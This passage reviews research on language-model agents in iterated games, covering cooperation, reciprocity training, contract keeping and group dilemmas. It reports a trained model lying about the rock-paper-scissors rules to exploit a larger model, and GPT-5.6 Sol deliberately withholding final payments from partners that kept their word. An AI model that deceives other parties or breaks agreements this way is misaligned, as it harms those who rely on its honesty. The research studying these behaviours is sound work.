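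Forgetting works like forgiveness and has the same drawback. When Liu and colleagues paired a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw the last 2 rounds with one that saw the last 80, the short-memory agent cooperated 28 percentage points more often. They blame the long-memory agent for the breakdown of trust. For self-protection, the short-memory agent is also a concern, because it kept cooperating with a co-player that cooperated less.

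Their fine-tuning experiment raises the same question. They trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, and the tests paired the model with copies of itself. It may have learned to value the future, or to cooperate whatever happens. Testing it against an agent that always defects would distinguish the two.

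A co-player that is ready to cooperate can also be hard to recognize after many defections. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, examined a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as it played the Prisoner's Dilemma against fixed strategies. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector and became more likely than not to defect. In nearly 95% of the tit-for-tat rounds where its final answer was wrong, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning.

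Constant defection and tit-for-tat can both produce a record of mutual defection, so if the model saw only such rounds, reading them more carefully wouldn't have told it which strategy it faced. It could have found out by cooperating once. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this test loses 1 point against either strategy, but if the co-player plays tit-for-tat, it restores cooperation and gains 2 points in every later round. With ten rounds left after the test, trying is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the co-player plays tit-for-tat. When a single betrayal loses so little and the relationship will continue, never taking the risk is the worse mistake. This changes if one betrayal can do lasting damage. If it would lose the agent 100 points instead of 1, ten rounds of restored cooperation would not make up for the loss, even if the co-player were certain to play tit-for-tat.

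## Evidence from language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far began training with random behaviour. A language model begins with habits learned from human text and from training that rewards helpfulness, and it often cooperates before anyone has trained it on a game. If these habits survive training for selfish reward, the results from small networks may not carry over to language models. But the habits could make a model easier to exploit, because a co-player can count on them.

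Piche and colleagues trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning and with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that teaches an agent to help its co-player after good treatment and harm it after bad treatment.

### Three games

The models played three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to a player, and both players can see all the values. They state how many of each item they want, and if the claims exceed the supply, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim. A player cooperates by leaving an item to the player who values it more, and defects by claiming everything.

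Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Ten coins are available, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, in which it can say anything, and then both claim coins at the same time. Both see the hands and claims before the next round, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it.

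In Trust-and-Split, if both players are honest and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins, each averages 50 points per round. If both always claim everything, each averages 27.5. A player who always claims everything against a cooperator averages 52.5, and the cooperator averages 25. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a weak temptation, because a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up only 2.5 points per round and earns its co-player 25 more.

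### Ordinary training still ends in greed

Piche and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every model reached greedy payoffs in all three games. In Split No-Comm, they learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models improved for a while and then collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started badly and became greedy without improving first. The trained agents still told each other the truth about their hands, but claimed all the coins.

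The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is a form of fixed concern for others. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents got 50.6. A player that followed the cooperative rule would have averaged 25, so the trained cooperators gave away more than that rule required.

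Both the drift to greed and the weakness of fixed concern match the results from small networks.

### Training a language model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, with Advantage Alignment. They repeated the training eight times with different random seeds. The table gives average rewards per round, with the first-named agent's reward first. The cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed scripts in Split No-Comm but were trained models in Trust-and-Split. The figure of 127.5 follows from the rules of the game.

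| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two cooperators** | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| **Two greedy agents** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| **Cooperator and greedy agent** | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment and greedy agent** | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| **Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator** | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

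In both Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two Advantage Alignment agents playing each other achieved about three-fifths of the possible gain from cooperation. Against a greedy agent, an Advantage Alignment agent earned only 0.5 points less in Split No-Comm and 1.3 less in Trust-and-Split than it would have by being greedy throughout. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost only the opening round to an agent that always defected.

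Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat was less effective. It worked reasonably well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, even though the prompts defined cooperation and defection.

The training needed more than the Advantage Alignment formula. In half of the games, the agent played an earlier version of itself, so that it didn't adapt only to its latest habits. Piche and colleagues also compared games that had started from the same random seed, so that a lucky deal would not look like good play. They then removed each part in turn, using three seeds:

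| Training | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **No earlier versions** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **No matched games** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **No Advantage Alignment term** | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every game. The other two parts each made a large difference in only one game, so it is hard to predict what a new game would require. The weight on the term also needed tuning. If it was too high, an agent could increase the term by doing badly itself, because the term multiplies the two players' results and the product of two negative results is positive.

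The method was not fully reliable even with this tuning. In Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greed. When the researchers applied the Trust-and-Split settings to Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, all three runs broke down after about 400 training steps and the model produced malformed text. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, which may explain the failure. The method requires access to the co-player's rewards during training, but not afterwards.

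### Trained exploiters

Piche and colleagues also ran the trained-exploiter test. They first trained a selfish copy of Qwen 2.5 against GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters, and kept the larger model's parameters fixed. After roughly 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap kept growing.

It did this partly by lying about the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it said that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore claim fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one such conversation, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic and never considered whether its co-player might be deceiving it. GPT-5 nano, another 2025 model, believed the same lie in a single training run. Both models were set to low reasoning effort, and a lie this easy to check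 might not have worked at a higher setting.

Language gives a co-player another way to exploit an agent, by changing what the agent believes about the game. This attack isn't possible in the Coin Game or Cleanup, where players can only move, collect things and fire beams.

By contrast, a selfish learner could not get ahead of the frozen Advantage Alignment agents over eight runs, and it learned to cooperate. This is stronger evidence of self-protection than most methods for small networks have. But the learner used the same base model and kind of training each time, and a different exploiter might have found a weakness. Because the agents were frozen, the experiment also could not test the kind of attack that Garcia Segura and colleagues demonstrated, in which a shaper gradually teaches a co-player that is still learning to accept a terrible deal.

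### When self-protection becomes exploitation

In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134.0 points against unconditional cooperators, which averaged 102.7. Mutual cooperation would have given each side 127.5. The agents gained 6.5 points by leaving the cooperators 24.8 points worse off, which is exploitation in the sense used here.

The two failed runs may explain much of this. If those agents claimed everything, as the scripted defector does, they account for about 60% of the cooperators' loss. The six successful agents would then have averaged about 131, and their cooperative co-players about 114. The same calculation for Trust-and-Split gives about 43 for the successful agents and 44 for the cooperators, which would mean no exploitation there. These are estimates, because the published averages cover all eight runs.

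An Advantage Alignment agent can be expected to exploit unconditional cooperators to some extent, because it gives weight to its co-player's reward only as a means of influencing how the co-player treats it. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by being generous to it. A designer who wants the agent to treat such co-players fairly would have to add that goal separately.

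### Strong models that guard themselves and break contracts

More capable models can have the same problem without any training on the game. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort. Each model played either a customer or a supplier in a catering business. Over 11 weeks, the customer paid in odd-numbered weeks and the supplier delivered in even-numbered weeks. Nobody enforced the contract, so either side could break it.

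To test whether models keep contracts, regardless of how well they negotiate them, the researchers supplied 180 ready-made contracts and three kinds of scripted partner. An unconditional complier keeps the contract whatever the other side does. A conditional complier keeps it until the other side breaks it. An exploiter never pays or delivers anything. The table covers the conditional complier and the exploiter.

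| Model | Broke contract first with a complier, as customer | Broke contract first with a complier, as supplier | Stopped paying an exploiter, as customer | Loss to an exploiter, as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 27.2% | 41.7% | 89.5% | $19.60 |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 44.4% | 16.1% | 99.2% | $11.40 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 90.0% | 28.9% | 100% | $0 |

The models generally protected themselves well. As suppliers, they all stopped delivering to an exploiter in every game, though Claude was slow to stop and lost much of its $20 or $40 starting capital.

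The agents were much less trustworthy with partners that kept their word. Once the supplier had delivered everything, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment. That payment is due a week after the last delivery, so the supplier has no way to respond. A co-player that knows which round is last can exploit tit-for-tat in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $366 as a customer by breaking contracts, compared with $344 for an agent scripted to comply in the same role.

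In settings with random prices and losses, the models broke contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as when they had a 55% chance, so the difficulty of meeting the terms does not by itself explain the breaches. A language model that classified the reasoning behind these breaches judged 94% of the customers' and 56% of the suppliers' to be deliberate.

Sajja and Zimmermann had told the models to maximise their own gain. When they added an instruction not to break the contract first, or said that the parties would deal with each other again, the models broke contracts in only about 3% to 13% of games. Suppliers given both additions were more reliable but earned much less than the scripted complier.

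Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted exploiters, while GPT-OSS-120B did not. The first two were newer and used more reasoning, but the tests also differed in difficulty. Sajja and Zimmermann's exploiter defected openly from the start, whereas Piche and colleagues' exploiter had been trained to find a weakness and could lie. Results against the open exploiter do not show how either newer model would do against the trained one.

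### Generous and extortionate partners

To help others and protect itself, an agent has to treat different co-players differently, and many earlier models hardly did so. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models from 2024 and 2025 play the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The games involved moral choices, such as whether to respect users' privacy, and the models' partners either always cooperated or always defected.

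Average cooperation ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also measured how closely a model's move matched its partner's previous one. An agent that ignores its partner scores about 50% on this measure. GPT-4o-mini scored 53% and Qwen3-235B scored 56%, so GPT-4o-mini mostly cooperated and Qwen3-235B mostly defected, regardless of what their partners did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded most to its partner, scoring 76%. The more cooperative models received lower payoffs, but this follows from the design. The partners never changed their behaviour, so defecting always gave a higher payoff.

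In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) used partners that do respond to the model's moves. Five small open models played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against generous and extortionate versions of Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies. The first column below shows how much more often a model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones, in percentage points. The second shows how much less often it cooperated after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

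| Model | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Drop after being exploited |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 53 | 93 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 33 | 47 |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** | 2 | 9 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 7 | 14 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | −12 | −28 |

The first three are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Two of them distinguished clearly between partners. Llama cooperated more often after being exploited, whereas self-protection requires cooperating less.

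Jung and colleagues count a large difference between partners as a success, but this is debatable when one partner is an extorter. As in the earlier example of extortion, an agent that always cooperates with the study's stronger extorter earns almost twice as much as one that always defects. The reasoning models mostly ended near mutual defection with extorters, which made extortion unprofitable but also lowered the models' own payoffs.

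The models don't seem to have refused to cooperate with extorters out of principle, either. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often estimated the chance that its partner would cooperate, calculated that defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round, and defected. This is the naive learner's mistake of treating the co-player as fixed. Jung and colleagues then added a one-sentence reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous partners rose from 53 to 80 points, because it kept cooperating with them while refusing to cooperate with extorters. The reminder hardly changed Llama's behaviour.

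### Habits that look like cooperation

Models can also look cooperative because they follow a fixed habit that happens to suit the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with five models in 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. The group does best by contributing nothing when that probability is below one half, and an average of 20 units per player when it is above.

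When each model played with copies of itself, most contributed about 20 units whatever the risk. Four of the five contributed even when there was no risk, so what looks like good cooperation at high risk may not be a response to the risk. The next table shows average contributions in three situations where a player would do best to contribute nothing.

| Model | With copies, no risk | With five partners who give nothing | With five partners who give the maximum |
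|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The second column of figures works like a fixed-defector test. One player can't reach the target alone, so anything it contributes is lost. This loss is waste rather than exploitation because the partners gain nothing, but it still shows poor self-protection. An agent may reasonably contribute for a few rounds to see what the others do. Once the target was out of reach, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing, while Qwen and Grok each contributed over 11 more units.

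Fixed habits also made mixed groups more likely to fail. Qwen usually contributed 2 units per round and then nothing in the last round. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Some models also took advantage of generosity. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units on average when it played with five Grok agents.

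Some of these results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. Qwen3-235B rarely cooperated in Backmann and colleagues' games but contributed steadily in Huynh and colleagues' games. Backmann and colleagues used it as a reasoning model, whereas Huynh and colleagues used a version without a thinking mode. GPT-5.6 Sol broke most of its contracts as a customer, while the related GPT-5.6 Luna usually paid its fair share when there was any risk.

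The instructions probably explain part of the difference between the two GPT models. Huynh and colleagues' standard prompt did not give the models a goal. When the researchers told the models that only their own payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna's contribution fell from about 20 units to 7.7 at 10% risk but stayed at about 20 at 90% risk. With the same instruction, Claude and Gemini stopped contributing almost entirely when there was no risk, but still gave about 20 units at 10% risk. A model's cooperation in one study may therefore depend as much on the wording of its goal as on any stable disposition.

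### Hundreds of agents

None of these experiments had more than six players. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 256 players by having each model write a strategy in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini described a strategy in words, then turned it into a program. The prompts asked for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. During a game, each program received the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

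The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of anyone earning more. The table shows the group's welfare after many rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best). The share of users with group-minded strategies is in brackets.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 65% (40%) | 4% (11%) |
| **Collective risk** | 57% (18%) | 23% (9%) |
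| **Shared resource** | 91% (56%) | 15% (19%) |

Larger groups did far worse in all three games. This agrees with the earlier argument that reciprocity is weak in groups, especially when players can't tell who defected. A small group can also consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and its members then do well enough for others to copy them. But in the public goods game, players also lose more by contributing as the group grows. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 and only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the loss nearly doubles. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of having more players to keep track of.

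Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation and seem to have found the reverse. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to the others. With copying, groups at 90% risk reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, copying favoured Gemini, which contributed its fair share, when the risk was moderate or high.

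Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept six players in each game. In a population of one group, an agent comes out ahead by doing better than its five partners, even if it causes the group to fail. In a larger population, its group also has to do well compared with other groups. Willis and colleagues instead kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups that played together, which made each player's contribution matter less. A marketplace with thousands of agents could therefore still support cooperation if the agents mostly deal with each other in small groups, but cooperation would be harder to sustain if thousands of agents drew on one shared resource.
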